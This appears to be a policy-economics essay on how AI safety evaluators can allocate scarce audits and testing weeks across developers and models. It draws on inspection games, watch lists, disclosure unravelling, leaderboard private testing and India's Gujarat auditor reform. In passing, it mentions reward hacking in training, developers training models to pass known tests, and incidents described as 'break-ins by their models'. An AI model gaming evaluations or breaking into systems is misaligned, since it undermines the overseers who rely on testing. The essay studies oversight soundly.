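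The evaluator could instead announce that it will draw from a named group of eight developers. Each of the eight then has a 12.5% chance of an audit, so the expected penalty for skipping the work is 5 units, equal to the saving. If developers do the work when the two are equal, the same single audit deters all eight from skipping it. The other two know they are exempt and skip the work. To avoid relying on this assumption about ties, the evaluator could name only seven developers, which raises the expected penalty to 5.7 units.

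Concentrating audits on some developers helps here only because the budget is too small to deter all ten. With 1.25 audits per round, the evaluator could deter all of them by giving each a 12.5% chance of being audited, and it would have no reason to exempt any. If developers differ, the evaluator should put its audits where they prevent the most harm. A developer with twice as much to gain from skipping needs twice the audit probability, so the evaluator may do better to use those audits to deter two others.

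The economist Edward Lazear made a similar argument in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006). Police with few patrol cars may do better to announce which roads they will watch, because drivers will at least slow down there. If police keep the roads secret, drivers may decide the risk of being caught is too low to slow down anywhere. Schools face the same choice over whether to tell pupils what an exam will cover. Telling them leads to teaching to the test, but that is better than no learning at all. If pupils would study the whole syllabus anyway, the school should keep the questions secret.

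The ten developers could instead represent ten hazards in a single AI model, of which the evaluator can test one. With a penalty of 50, the evaluator should announce a shortlist of eight. With a penalty of 70, it should leave all ten open to testing, because the developer's expected penalty is 5.6 units even with a 10% chance of a test. As in a security game, the evaluator should still keep the exact tasks secret, or the developer could train its model to pass them without making it safer.

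Jan Eeckhout, Nicola Persico and Petra Todd explained police crackdowns this way in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (2010). The police may gain by watching one group intensively and another lightly, even when the groups are identical, and they can choose the groups at random. An AI evaluator could redraw its list of eight each year so that no developer was permanently exempt. It would have to announce each new list before developers decided how much safety work to do.

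Whether concentrating audits deters more developers depends on how much their gains from skipping differ. In the example, all ten have the same gain, so an expected penalty of 4 deters nobody and one of 5 deters everyone it applies to. Suppose instead that their gains are distributed evenly between 0 and 10. One audit spread over all ten deters the 40% whose gain is below 4, or four developers. Concentrated on eight, it deters half of them, which is also four. An evaluator should therefore concentrate audits only if it has reason to think that many developers' gains are slightly above the expected penalty they would face if audits were spread over everyone. Nobody has measured whether this is true of AI developers.

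### When the evaluator can act only on what developers claim

A benefits agency usually has to treat people who make the same claim alike, so it can't name eight applicants to audit and exempt the rest. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies this problem. In its model, the agency announces how often it will audit each kind of claim, and applicants then decide whether to lie. If several patterns of lying are possible, the model assumes applicants settle on the one that is worst for the agency.

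The main theorem gives a method for calculating an audit plan as close to the best as the agency likes, in a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of claim types. The search is short because applicants' behaviour follows a simple pattern. Those whose honest claim pays more than the best available lie tell the truth, and everyone else tells whichever lie pays best. If $u$ is the amount that a liar can expect to keep, the audit probability that brings claim $k$ down to that level is

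$$p_k = \frac{\text{payment}_k - u}{\text{penalty}_k}.$$

The agency therefore audits claims with large payments more often, unless their penalties are larger too. It makes the claims equally attractive to liars, much as ORIGAMI does with targets for attackers. It then leaves one claim very slightly more attractive than the rest, so that any remaining liars all choose it.

Claiming the "similarly safe or safer" exemption in the EU's Code of Practice is valuable to an AI developer. Das and colleagues don't discuss AI developers, but their reasoning suggests checking this claim more often than claims that save the developer less.

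They also show why it is dangerous to leave applicants indifferent between lying and telling the truth. In an example with two types of claim, paying 1 and 2, the penalty for a false high claim is 4. If the agency audits fewer than a quarter of high claims, everyone makes a high claim. If it audits more than a quarter, everyone tells the truth. At exactly a quarter, applicants with low entitlements are indifferent, and in the worst case they all lie. The agency's payoff is then 0.25, compared with almost 1.9 if it audits slightly more. The evaluator with ten developers faces a similar sharp drop in its worst-case payoff at 12.5%, which is a good reason to name seven instead of eight.

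With a fixed budget, the agency needs a minimum number of audits. If the number is at or below

$$n \times \frac{\text{extra payment from the highest claim}}{\text{penalty for a false highest claim}},$$

where $n$ is the number of applicants, everyone making the highest claim is an equilibrium under any audit plan. The agency can then do no better than spend its whole budget on that claim. For ten developers with a gain of 5 and a penalty of 50, the minimum is one audit if audits never miss, or 1.25 if they detect 80% of false claims. The evaluator who named eight developers got round this limit only because it could treat identical developers differently. A public regulator might find that hard to defend in court.

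Das and colleagues also prove that a higher penalty never hurts the agency, because it can reduce its audits in proportion and save money without changing applicants' behaviour. The evaluator in the inspection game could make the same saving, but a committed agency can instead keep auditing at the same rate and deter more people. Their model assumes that the penalty is at least as large as the payment, so that nobody would lie if an audit were certain. This assumption may not hold in AI evaluation.

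### When penalties are small

In *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988), Winston Harrington proposed a way to get more compliance out of small penalties, to explain why American firms mostly obeyed pollution rules although regulators seldom fined them. In his model, the regulator keeps two lists of firms and rarely inspects those on the ordinary list. If it catches one breaking the rules, it moves that firm to the second list, where inspections are much more frequent. A firm can return to the ordinary list by complying.

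The rule works because a firm on the second list has something to lose besides the fine. Suppose the penalty for skipping safety work is only 10. With a single list, the evaluator would have to audit each developer 62.5% of the time. With two lists, it could use these rules:

1. It audits developers on the ordinary list in 10% of rounds. If it catches one skipping the work, it fines the developer 10 and moves it to a watch list.
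2. It audits developers on the watch list in 40% of rounds and fines them 10 for each violation it finds.
3. When a developer on the watch list passes an audit, it has a one-in-four chance of returning to the ordinary list.

On the ordinary list, a developer saves 5 by skipping the work and faces an expected fine of only 0.8, so it skips. On the watch list, it wants to return to the ordinary list. If it cares about future releases as much as the current one, being on the ordinary list is worth 23.3 units more than being on the watch list. A developer that fails an audit loses 10 to the fine and a one-in-four chance of that gain, for a total of 15.8 units. An audit rate of 39.5%, just below the evaluator's 40%, is enough to deter it from skipping the work while on the watch list.

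In the long run, about 44% of developers are on the watch list and compliant. For ten developers, the evaluator needs an average of 2.3 audits per round to keep 4.4 of them compliant. The same 2.3 audits would deter no developers if the evaluator spread them evenly, and 3.7 if it concentrated them permanently on a named group.

The drawback is that every developer on the ordinary list is skipping the work, and the regulator is relying on catching some of them. The rule also works only if developers care enough about future releases. If each valued the next release 10% less than the current one, the 40% audit rate would no longer be enough. AI companies in a race may discount future releases even more.

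Harrington's rule resembles something evaluators already do, as when METR investigated OpenAI and Anthropic after the break-ins by their models. Extra scrutiny after an incident can reveal further problems, and expecting it can make developers more careful beforehand. But it deters developers only if they dislike the scrutiny and can't leave the list by ending their cooperation.

### Effort moves towards what the evaluator watches

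The threat of an audit can also change which safety work a developer does. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that people who do several tasks shift their effort to the ones that are easy to measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the same idea to AI systems in training.

*Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) applies it to developers under audit. In the paper, an auditor receives statistics about several kinds of harm, such as the rate at which a screening system wrongly rejects people from a particular group. Differential privacy protects the people in the data by adding random noise to each statistic. Making one statistic more accurate uses more of a fixed privacy budget and leaves less for the others. The auditor also has limited staff to follow up on what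 the statistics show.

The auditor announces how it will divide accuracy and follow-up among the harms. The developer then chooses how much effort to put into reducing each one. It tries to minimise the cost of that effort plus the remaining harm, counting each harm only to the extent that the auditor can observe it. It therefore works hardest on the harms the auditor watches most closely.

Burnat and Davidson judge an audit plan by its "observability gap". For each category of harm, they multiply the remaining harm by its importance to society and by a score for how poorly the auditor can observe it, then add up the results. In their example, three harms start equally large, but the first has an importance weight of 3 and the other two have a weight of 1.

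| | Equal attention to each harm | More attention to the first harm |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up capacity | 33%, 33%, 33% | 60%, 20%, 20% |
| Developer's effort | 0.18, 0.18, 0.18 | 0.38, 0.05, 0.05 |
| Harm remaining in each category | 0.84, 0.84, 0.84 | 0.69, 0.95, 0.95 |
| Total harm, weighted by importance | 4.19 | 3.97 |
| Observability gap | 3.31 | 2.74 |

The gap falls by 17%, but weighted harm falls by only 5%. The gap can shrink simply because the auditor is looking in a more important place, and on these figures it would have fallen to 2.73 even if the developer had changed nothing. The benefit of the developer's response is the 5% reduction in weighted harm, which depends on the weights. Total unweighted harm rises from 2.51 to 2.59, because the developer has almost stopped working on the two harms that the auditor neglects.

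A developer's response can also widen the gap. Burnat and Davidson prove this for two equally large harms when the developer has a fixed budget for safety work and spends all of it. If the auditor observes one harm better than the other, the developer puts more effort into reducing that one. Because effort has diminishing returns, this shift adds more harm in the neglected category than it removes in the other. The gap is then larger than under an equal split, provided that the neglected harm matters enough.

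They also propose a method that predicts the developer's response and adjusts the audit plan to it. In simulations where society gives the harms different weights, the method reduced the gap by 20–44% compared with giving every harm equal attention. Much of that improvement came from focusing on the more important harms, and compared with a plan that already did so, the method reduced the gap by 13–20%. When all harms had equal weight, it did 5–14% better than equal attention, and under the tightest privacy budget it made little difference.

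Burnat and Davidson caution that the gap does not measure undetected harm and that nobody has tested whether real developers respond as they do in the model. They also know of no AI audit that works this way yet. Their results are about how to divide effort among harms within one audit, so they are little help in choosing which developers to test. They do apply when an institute divides its time on a single AI model between, for example, cyber attacks and biological weapons. If the institute announces that it will concentrate on cyber attacks, the developer may move its own specialists there too, and biological weapons would then get less attention from both.

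### Should the evaluator disclose how much it will audit?

In the ten-developer example, the list of eight must be announced, because a secret list would not change what developers do. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compares announced and secret audits in a different setting, where people ask a company to delete their data after it has trained a model on that data. The company can use machine unlearning, a set of techniques for removing the influence of particular data from a trained model, but thorough unlearning makes the model less accurate. An auditor chooses how many tests to run and fines the company if any test shows that the data still influence the model.

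When the audit plan is secret, the company in the model becomes less thorough as deletion requests increase, because thorough unlearning then does more damage to accuracy. Poor unlearning is easier to detect, so if the fine is high and there are already many requests, the auditor can run fewer tests and still catch the company more often. In a simulation based on a small model that recognises handwritten digits, the number of tests began to fall once requests covered about 4.5% of the data with a fine of 20, and about 3.7% with a fine of 30. If fines are low or requests are few, the auditor should run more tests as requests increase.

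A regulator that audits less is therefore not always lax. But compliance gets worse throughout this process, so a rising detection rate isn't evidence that the audits are working. Lin and colleagues compare the result with recent policy in China, which has high fines and now conducts some data audits less often, and in Europe, where some countries conduct them more often. Many other differences between China and Europe could explain this contrast.

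They also find that the auditor always does better by announcing the number of tests, but their auditor values revenue from fines as well as compliance. If it cares enough about revenue, it uses the announcement to commit to fewer tests, and the company complies less. A safety institute that collects no fines would have no reason to do this. It could announce more tests than it would otherwise choose, and so persuade the developer to do more work.

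### What does a failed evaluation cost a developer?

All of these results depend on a penalty, and the voluntary testing in Britain and the United States carries no legal penalty. A developer whose model does badly may still have to fix it or delay its launch, and may get bad publicity or lose a government contract. But bad publicity requires someone to publish the result, and CAISI no longer publishes its research.

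A developer can also refuse the test. Suppose that refusing would cost it $R$ in reputation and official goodwill. A developer that skips safety work can either accept the evaluation and expect to lose $adF$, or refuse it and lose $R$. It will do the work only if both are at least as large as the gain:

$$adF \ge g \quad \text{and} \quad R \ge g.$$

Raising the penalty for failure doesn't help if a developer loses little by refusing evaluation. In the ten-developer example, a company that would lose only 3 units by refusing would skip the work and keep the evaluator out, however large the penalty for failing. The same applies to Harrington's watch list, which a developer could leave by withdrawing its consent.

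Some developers may even welcome a finding, as the credit that OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI suggests. If the institute reports a flaw privately and the developer can fix it before release, the developer has received free expert testing and might do less of its own. The evaluation would still find flaws, but it would not deter developers from leaving them in their models.

The European Union has stronger powers. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model for breaching its duties under the Act, withholding information or refusing access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Poor test results are not an offence in themselves, but they may be evidence that the developer failed to assess or reduce a risk. The penalty for refusing access means that a developer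 cannot simply decline an evaluation, as it can when testing is voluntary.

The Commission has been able to impose these fines only since August 2026, so their deterrent effect depends on how developers expect it to behave. The precedent from data protection is discouraging. According to a figure cited by Lin and colleagues, only 1.3% of investigations by European data protection authorities between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. If an audit is certain, detection is 80% and only 1.3% of detected violations lead to the maximum fine, the expected penalty is about €6 million. That would not deter a company from skipping safety work that cost more. The expected penalty could be higher, because some of those investigations presumably found no violation, and the Commission may be stricter with a few large AI companies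 than national authorities have been with thousands of ordinary firms.

Fines also require evidence, much of which the developer controls. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model a company that sells AI systems to customers who can't easily switch and so have little reason to monitor the system they use. The seller makes its system only as open to inspection as the rules require. In a worked example with an initial 60% risk of harm, the seller reduces the risk only to 37%. Making it easier to switch lowers this to 27%. Also adding strong independent audit rights lowers it to zero, but the example assumes that these rights expose the seller to as much enforcement as if detection were certain.

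The Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market, which could cost the developer more than a fine. Suppose one model brings in a quarter of the €20 billion developer's revenue, and the Commission's action keeps it off sale everywhere. The developer would lose revenue equal to the maximum fine in a little over six weeks. If only European sales stopped, and they made up a fifth of the model's total sales, losing that much would take about seven months.

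## How do the incentives of evaluators and developers differ?

Under the allocation rules so far, the evaluator can spend its weeks wherever they do the most good. In practice, the developer has to agree to most of those weeks, and it values them differently than the evaluator does.

### What one more week is worth to each side

Another week of testing before release delays the developer's revenue and may let a rival launch first. Its staff also have to set up access and answer questions. Charnock and colleagues also identify a risk of leaks. An evaluator that sees the probabilities behind a model's answers can sometimes work out details of its architecture, and one that works for several companies may unintentionally pass know-how between them. A worrying result may also reach the press. In return, the developer gets early warning of flaws, more credibility with customers and governments,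 and a record of outside testing that could help in court if the model later causes harm.

The evaluator gains information and a chance to influence the release. But it also needs developers who will give it access again, funders who think the work is worthwhile, and findings it can publish. A month of testing that finds no problems does little to impress funders, even when that result is correct, and a developer may not invite the evaluator back after a harsh report.

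Evaluators and developers disagree mainly about when to stop testing. Both want to avoid catastrophic flaws in released models, and both want to avoid false alarms. Extra time also helps prevent false alarms, because evaluators can rerun tests and correct their mistakes.

The three-model example shows how large that disagreement can be. Suppose each developer bears a fifth of the harm its model causes, through lost customers and lawsuits, and loses 0.1 units for each week of delay. At first, testing reduces the expected harm from Model B by 1.25 units a week. The developer's share of that reduction is 0.25 units, so it welcomes the test. After 3.7 weeks, its share of the weekly reduction has fallen to 0.1 units and it wants to ship.

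| Model | Weeks the developer would accept | Weeks it would accept if it bore all the harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6.4 |
| B | 3.7 | 10.1 |
| C | 2.8 | 9.2 |

The developers would accept only 6.4 weeks in total, so the evaluator would have to leave nearly half of its 12 weeks unused. The expected remaining harm would be 6 units, compared with 3.77 under the plan for chance failures. Model A would get no testing. Delaying a flagship probably costs its developer more than delaying another model, which would make that developer even less willing to accept testing.

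The one-fifth share is invented, but *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives a reason to expect a share below one. In its model, a developer supplies a language model to several competing firms, and those firms pay for any accidents. The developer benefits from safety work only through the fees it can negotiate. Because the firms keep part of the gain, the developer may invest too little. The model covers everyday errors, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, and does not include an evaluator. For catastrophes, the developer's share could be smaller still, since a company cannot lose more than it owns.

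### How the developer's choices move the budget

An evaluator without legal powers needs a developer's permission to test its model. If B's developer refuses, the evaluator can only divide its 12 weeks between A and C, and the expected harm remaining rises from 3.8 to 6.3 units. If A's careful developer refuses instead, it rises only to 4.0. A refusal therefore does the most damage when it comes from the developer whose model carries the most expected harm, and that developer may well have the most to hide. A funder that counts completed evaluations would see no difference between the two cases.

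The developer usually also decides how long evaluators have to test a model. AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and so short a window limits coverage however much money the evaluator has. Charnock and colleagues note that external evaluators can often only send queries and read answers, with little technical information and no way to verify much of it. If they get access only after release, query caps may also leave too few trials for reliable statistics.

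Companies often volunteer for assessments that no law requires. This shows that they gain from the access they choose to give, which may be much less than the evaluator needs. Charnock and colleagues therefore seem to infer too much when they suggest, based on this volunteering, that wider access may benefit developers on balance.

Choosing the evaluator gives a developer another advantage. Suppose a model has a flaw that any one evaluator would find half the time. A developer that privately commissions three evaluations has an 87.5% chance of getting at least one clean report, if the evaluators' misses are independent. If it publishes only that report, readers will think the flaw had a 50% chance of being found. A developer can gain a similar advantage by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best result.

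### Why silence does not give bad results away

Customers could in theory protect themselves by treating an unpublished evaluation result as a sign of a poor one. Suppose an evaluation gives each model a safety score, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. Developers can publish their scores or withhold them, but they can't lie. If nobody published, customers would assume every model scored 50, the average. Every developer with a score above 50 would then publish. The remaining developers would now average 25, so those above 25 would publish too, and so on until only the worst had any reason to stay silent. Economists call this unravelling. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981.

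Unravelling stops early if some developers have no score to publish and customers can't tell which ones they are. Suppose this is true of a quarter of developers, perhaps because they couldn't find an evaluator in time. Let $t$ be the score at which a developer is indifferent between publishing and silence. It must equal the average score that customers expect from a silent developer:

$$t = \frac{0.25 \times 50 + 0.75 \times \frac{t}{100} \times \frac{t}{2}}{0.25 + 0.75 \times \frac{t}{100}}, \qquad t \approx 33.$$

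The first term in the numerator represents the developers without a score, who are average, and the second represents those hiding a score below $t$. Half of all developers are now silent, and half of these have nothing to publish while the rest are hiding scores that average 17. Customers treat every silent developer as if it had scored 33, which is unfairly low for the untested developers and too high for those hiding scores.

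If a fraction $p$ of developers have no score, the general solution is

$$t = 100 \times \frac{\sqrt{p}}{1 + \sqrt{p}}.$$

Even when only 4% of developers have an innocent reason for not reporting a score, developers who score below about 17 can stay silent and be mistaken for them. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that companies can keep silent in this way when outsiders are unsure whether they have any news.

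AI developers have many innocent reasons for not publishing evaluation results. The evaluator may have run out of time, the results may be classified, or a contract may forbid publication. When CAISI stopped publishing its assessments, every American developer gained a good explanation for why its model had no CAISI report. A public list of which models entered testing, when, and with which evaluator would make it much harder to use these reasons as cover, even if the results stayed confidential. The list would have to include tests that developers commission privately, or developers could still choose which of those to disclose.

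### Private testing before a leaderboard release

The best-documented case of selective disclosure in AI comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which volunteers compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It measures what users like, not safety specifically. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, sampled its contests between January and March 2025 and identified the private models in them. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and 16 more on a leaderboard for vision models. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard, and academic laboratories had none. A developer could test many variants, release the one that scored best, and leave the other scores unpublished.

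The size of the advantage is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated it but report the result inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the figure depends on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. LMArena estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive.

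Singh and colleagues also ran a real experiment in which they submitted the same model twice without telling the organisers. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Both scores had margins of error of about 20 points, so the difference could be noise, as LMArena says. But a developer that publishes the higher of two scores benefits even if the difference is noise. If Meta's 27 variants had been identical and had margins that wide, the best score would have been about 20 points too high on average. New votes on the released model would later gradually remove this advantage.

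Choosing among variants that really differ can bring a lasting gain. Singh and colleagues submitted two release candidates of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. LMArena considers this a benefit of private testing because it helps developers find their best model, which is reasonable when the test measures what users want. But in a safety evaluation, a developer that keeps trying versions until one passes may just find the version whose flaws the test misses.

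LMArena also says that every developer may test privately, subject to capacity, and that its policy has been public since March 2024. It promised that when a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in. As of September 2025, LMArena's policy was to list only generally available models. LMArena had earlier replied that it published a score only for the released model, but this did not convince the programmer Simon Willison. He argued that the unpublished scores would help the public judge a company's work, and that hiding them rewards companies for gaming the leaderboard. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, so both sides have an interest in the dispute.

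Volunteers' votes are the Arena's evaluation budget, and Singh and colleagues also examined how it was divided. OpenAI's models received an estimated 20.4% of the data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. A single OpenAI or Google model took part in up to 34% of a day's contests, while the highest figure for Reka, a small developer, was 3.3%. The organisers had once proposed sending votes to the comparisons with the most uncertain outcomes, but LMArena says it shows the strongest models more often to improve users' experience. An evaluator that depends on volunteers has to keep them interested, and here that meant collecting fewer votes where they would have been most informative.

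The votes and prompts are also useful to developers. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on a mixture containing 70% Arena data, its win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replies that this benchmark uses a fixed set of 500 questions and an AI judge, so the gain may not carry over to the Arena. Still, more testing may also give a developer more material to prepare for the next test.

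### Fees, access and political direction

Evaluators have conflicts of interest of their own. The most obvious arises when the company being tested pays the evaluator, as Anthropic will pay Accenture for its embedded evaluation. Credit rating agencies have long worked this way. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake.

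Refusing fees solves only part of the problem, because an unpaid evaluator still needs the developer to grant access. To be invited back, it may soften a report or choose tests that the developer will tolerate. Outsiders would find this hard to detect, since a softened report can look just like a report on a safer model.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates what happens when an evaluator becomes a business. The simulation has six AI developers, an evaluator, a regulator, the media, funders and 51 customer groups. Language models or fixed rules decide for the developers, regulator and funders. In the "evaluator capture" condition, developers can pay for several attempts at a benchmark and keep the best score. Paying developers also get an early indication of what new benchmarks will reward.

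Dave and colleagues ran this comparison with language models making the decisions, but from only two random starting points, or seeds. In both runs, the gap between benchmark scores and what customers got was wider with capture, by 0.011 and 0.008. If capture had no effect, both changes would still be positive one time in four. A wider gap is also unsurprising, because keeping the best of several noisy scores raises scores without improving the models.

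The effect on competition depended on whether decisions followed fixed rules or came from language models. Under fixed rules, with 30 seeds, market concentration rose by 0.041 on an index that runs from near 0 to 1, although a difference that large could easily be chance ($p \approx 0.20$). With language models, it fell by 0.029. In the language-model runs, one developer gained about 8 percentage points of market share while cutting the share of its budget spent on safety, whereas the researchers had expected customers to move towards safer developers. Dave and colleagues treat these results as hypotheses, and the evidence supports little more than that.

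A government institute can avoid fees, but it answers to politicians. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer links the decision partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, where Burns had worked. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, although its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI still appeared in July. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute has filled in since.

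AP reported in November, citing two anonymous former officials, that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring the centre more prominence and money. AP describes no case in which anyone changed a finding. Even so, a government that favours some companies over others could steer testing towards the ones it dislikes, whatever their models' risks.

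Political control can also make testing less useful even when the amount of testing stays the same, because more testing prevents no harm if nobody acts on the findings. CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's Mythos days before the government forced the model offline, but Transformer concludes that the evaluation had little influence on the decision.

### The auditor experiment in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy for auditors' conflicts of interest over fees in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute had needed a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to measure its pollution in three seasons and report to the state regulator.

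The system already had safeguards. The regulator recertified auditors every two years and could strike them off for false reports, and no audit firm could work for the same factory for more than three years in a row. Yet factories paid about 24,000 rupees per audit, when a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

The experiment ran for two years, beginning in 2009, and covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose about half of them at random for a new system with four parts:

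1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of these back-checks but not when they would happen.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed the same.

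To measure the old system, the researchers also ran back-checks at some of the other factories, without warning the auditors. Auditors reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, while the back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors had placed 73% of their particulate readings just below the limit, in the top quarter of the legal range, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

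The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution under the new one. Their honesty therefore depended heavily on the terms of the job, so hiring people of good character may not be enough to solve the problem.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system than at the others, and the dirtiest factories had improved most. This comparison leaves out factories that received extra inspections in a parallel experiment.

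Duflo and colleagues introduced the parts as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that each part depends on the others. Auditors who are paid more but not back-checked are still free to take bribes. If they are back-checked but not randomly assigned, they still have a reason to build a reputation for leniency. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the work. There is some evidence, though not from the randomised comparison, that paying auditors for accuracy improved reporting further in the second year.

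The regulator's powers probably mattered too. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of these factories, so polluters had reason to fear a more accurate report.

### Which parts could AI evaluation copy?

Random assignment would need a list of qualified evaluators and a body with the authority to choose among them. A public registry of auditors, the approach California has taken up, could provide the list. Registration alone would probably do little, since Gujarat's dishonest auditors were all certified. The pool would also be small. If only two organisations can test whether a model helps with biological weapons, a developer has a good chance of guessing which one it will get. Developers may also object to revealing their secrets to an evaluator they didn't choose, though vetting everyone on the list in advance would partly address that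 objection.

Central payment looks easier. Developers could pay a levy into a common fund, which would pay evaluators a fixed fee regardless of their findings. The fund should base the fee on the cost of a thorough test. An unusually low market price would be a warning that evaluators are skipping work, as it was in Gujarat.

In 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum proposed minimum conditions for independent evaluation in its AEF-1 standard. Dave and colleagues summarise the standard as covering access to the model, pay that depends on results, and when evaluators should withdraw because of a conflict. Charnock and colleagues add that the access must be sufficient to assess the characteristics being evaluated. These conditions address obvious abuses, but a fixed fee doesn't remove the incentive to be lenient if the developer can hire someone else next time. Gujarat's reform fixed the fee and also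 took that choice away.

Back-checks are easier in AI in one way, because a second evaluator can test exactly the same version of a model as long as the developer keeps it available, whereas a factory's emissions change from day to day. But a rare flaw may not show up in every test. If the first evaluator reports nothing and the second finds a flaw, the first may have been dishonest, careless or unlucky.

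Planting flaws would help tell these apart. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which an employer secretly changes something at random and checks whether the monitor reports it. An AI regulator could ask a developer to train a known flaw into a test version of its model and see how many evaluators find it. The results would provide a basis for paying evaluators for accuracy, since there is otherwise no equivalent of a pollution reading to check their reports against. They would also give a direct estimate of coverage, but only for flaws like the planted ones, and only if evaluators couldn't recognise the test version.

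Checking evaluators' work takes time away from testing. In the three-model example, repeating 20% of the tests would take 2 of the 12 weeks and leave 10 for the original tests. If the repeated tests found nothing new, the expected harm remaining would rise from 3.77 to 4.46 units. The checks would still be worthwhile if they stopped evaluators from hiding about one finding in ten. Gujarat's auditors falsified far more than that under the old system, but nobody has measured the rate among AI evaluators.

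The threat of penalties behind the reports is the hardest part of Gujarat's scheme to copy. In a voluntary scheme, a developer can refuse a randomly assigned evaluator or ignore its findings. The European Commission can fine a company for refusing access, which is closer to the power Gujarat's regulator had, so the full scheme would be easier to try in the EU than in Britain or the United States.

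## What happens when several evaluators choose separately?

The allocation rules so far assume one evaluator with one budget. AISI, CAISI, METR and the commercial auditors each have their own budget and choose which models to test. If they all rank the models the same way and start at the top, they will all test the same one.

Evaluators already choose some of the same developers. CAISI has agreements with five American developers, and its partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). AISI tests models from both companies and from Google. An evaluator that wanted to avoid repeating AISI's work would struggle to find out what AISI had tested. When an MP asked in January 2026 which developers had given AISI early access, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government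 gives no "running commentary" on testing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### Two evaluators and three models

Suppose two evaluators each have six of the running example's 12 weeks. Model B still has the highest expected harm before testing, at 5 units, followed by C at 4 and A at 2. The harm that remains after testing depends on how the evaluators divide their time among the models and on whether they miss the same flaws.

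| How the evaluators spend their weeks | Harm remaining if they miss flaws independently | Harm remaining if they run identical tests |
|---|---|---|
| Both spend six weeks on B | 6.25 | 7.12 |
| Each spends 3.4 weeks on B and 2.6 on C | 4.01 | 6.22 |
| One spends six weeks on B, the other six on C | 4.01 | 4.01 |
| Joint plan without overlap: 5.5 weeks on B, 4.6 on C, 1.9 on A | 3.77 | 3.77 |

In the second row, each evaluator follows the rule of equal marginal returns as if it were alone. If their tests miss flaws independently, they lose only a little by not talking to each other, because neither reaches A. If they run identical tests, one of them wastes all six weeks.

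Evaluators are more likely to miss the same flaws if they use the same public benchmarks. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, a company that builds benchmarks, warns in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, so a good score may reflect familiarity with the questions. Sharing software is less of a problem. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several national institutes use Inspect, AISI's free evaluation framework. Each institute can still write its own tasks for Inspect, but a fault in the framework could affect all their results.

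Even when evaluators' tests are independent, testing the same model twice isn't always worthwhile. After one evaluator has spent six weeks on B, a second evaluator's first week on B would prevent only 0.25 units of harm, compared with 0.88 units on an untested C. The second evaluator should choose B only if B's initial expected harm was more than about 4.5 times C's. A flagship model could exceed that threshold if a flaw in it would be catastrophic.

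Evaluators have a better reason to overlap when their skills differ. Suppose half of all flaws concern cyberattacks and half concern chemistry, and each evaluator finds flaws in its own field at the usual rate but none in the other. If one tests only B and the other only C, 7.5 units of harm remain. If both test only B, 7.1 remain. The best result is 6.2, when each divides its time between B and C.

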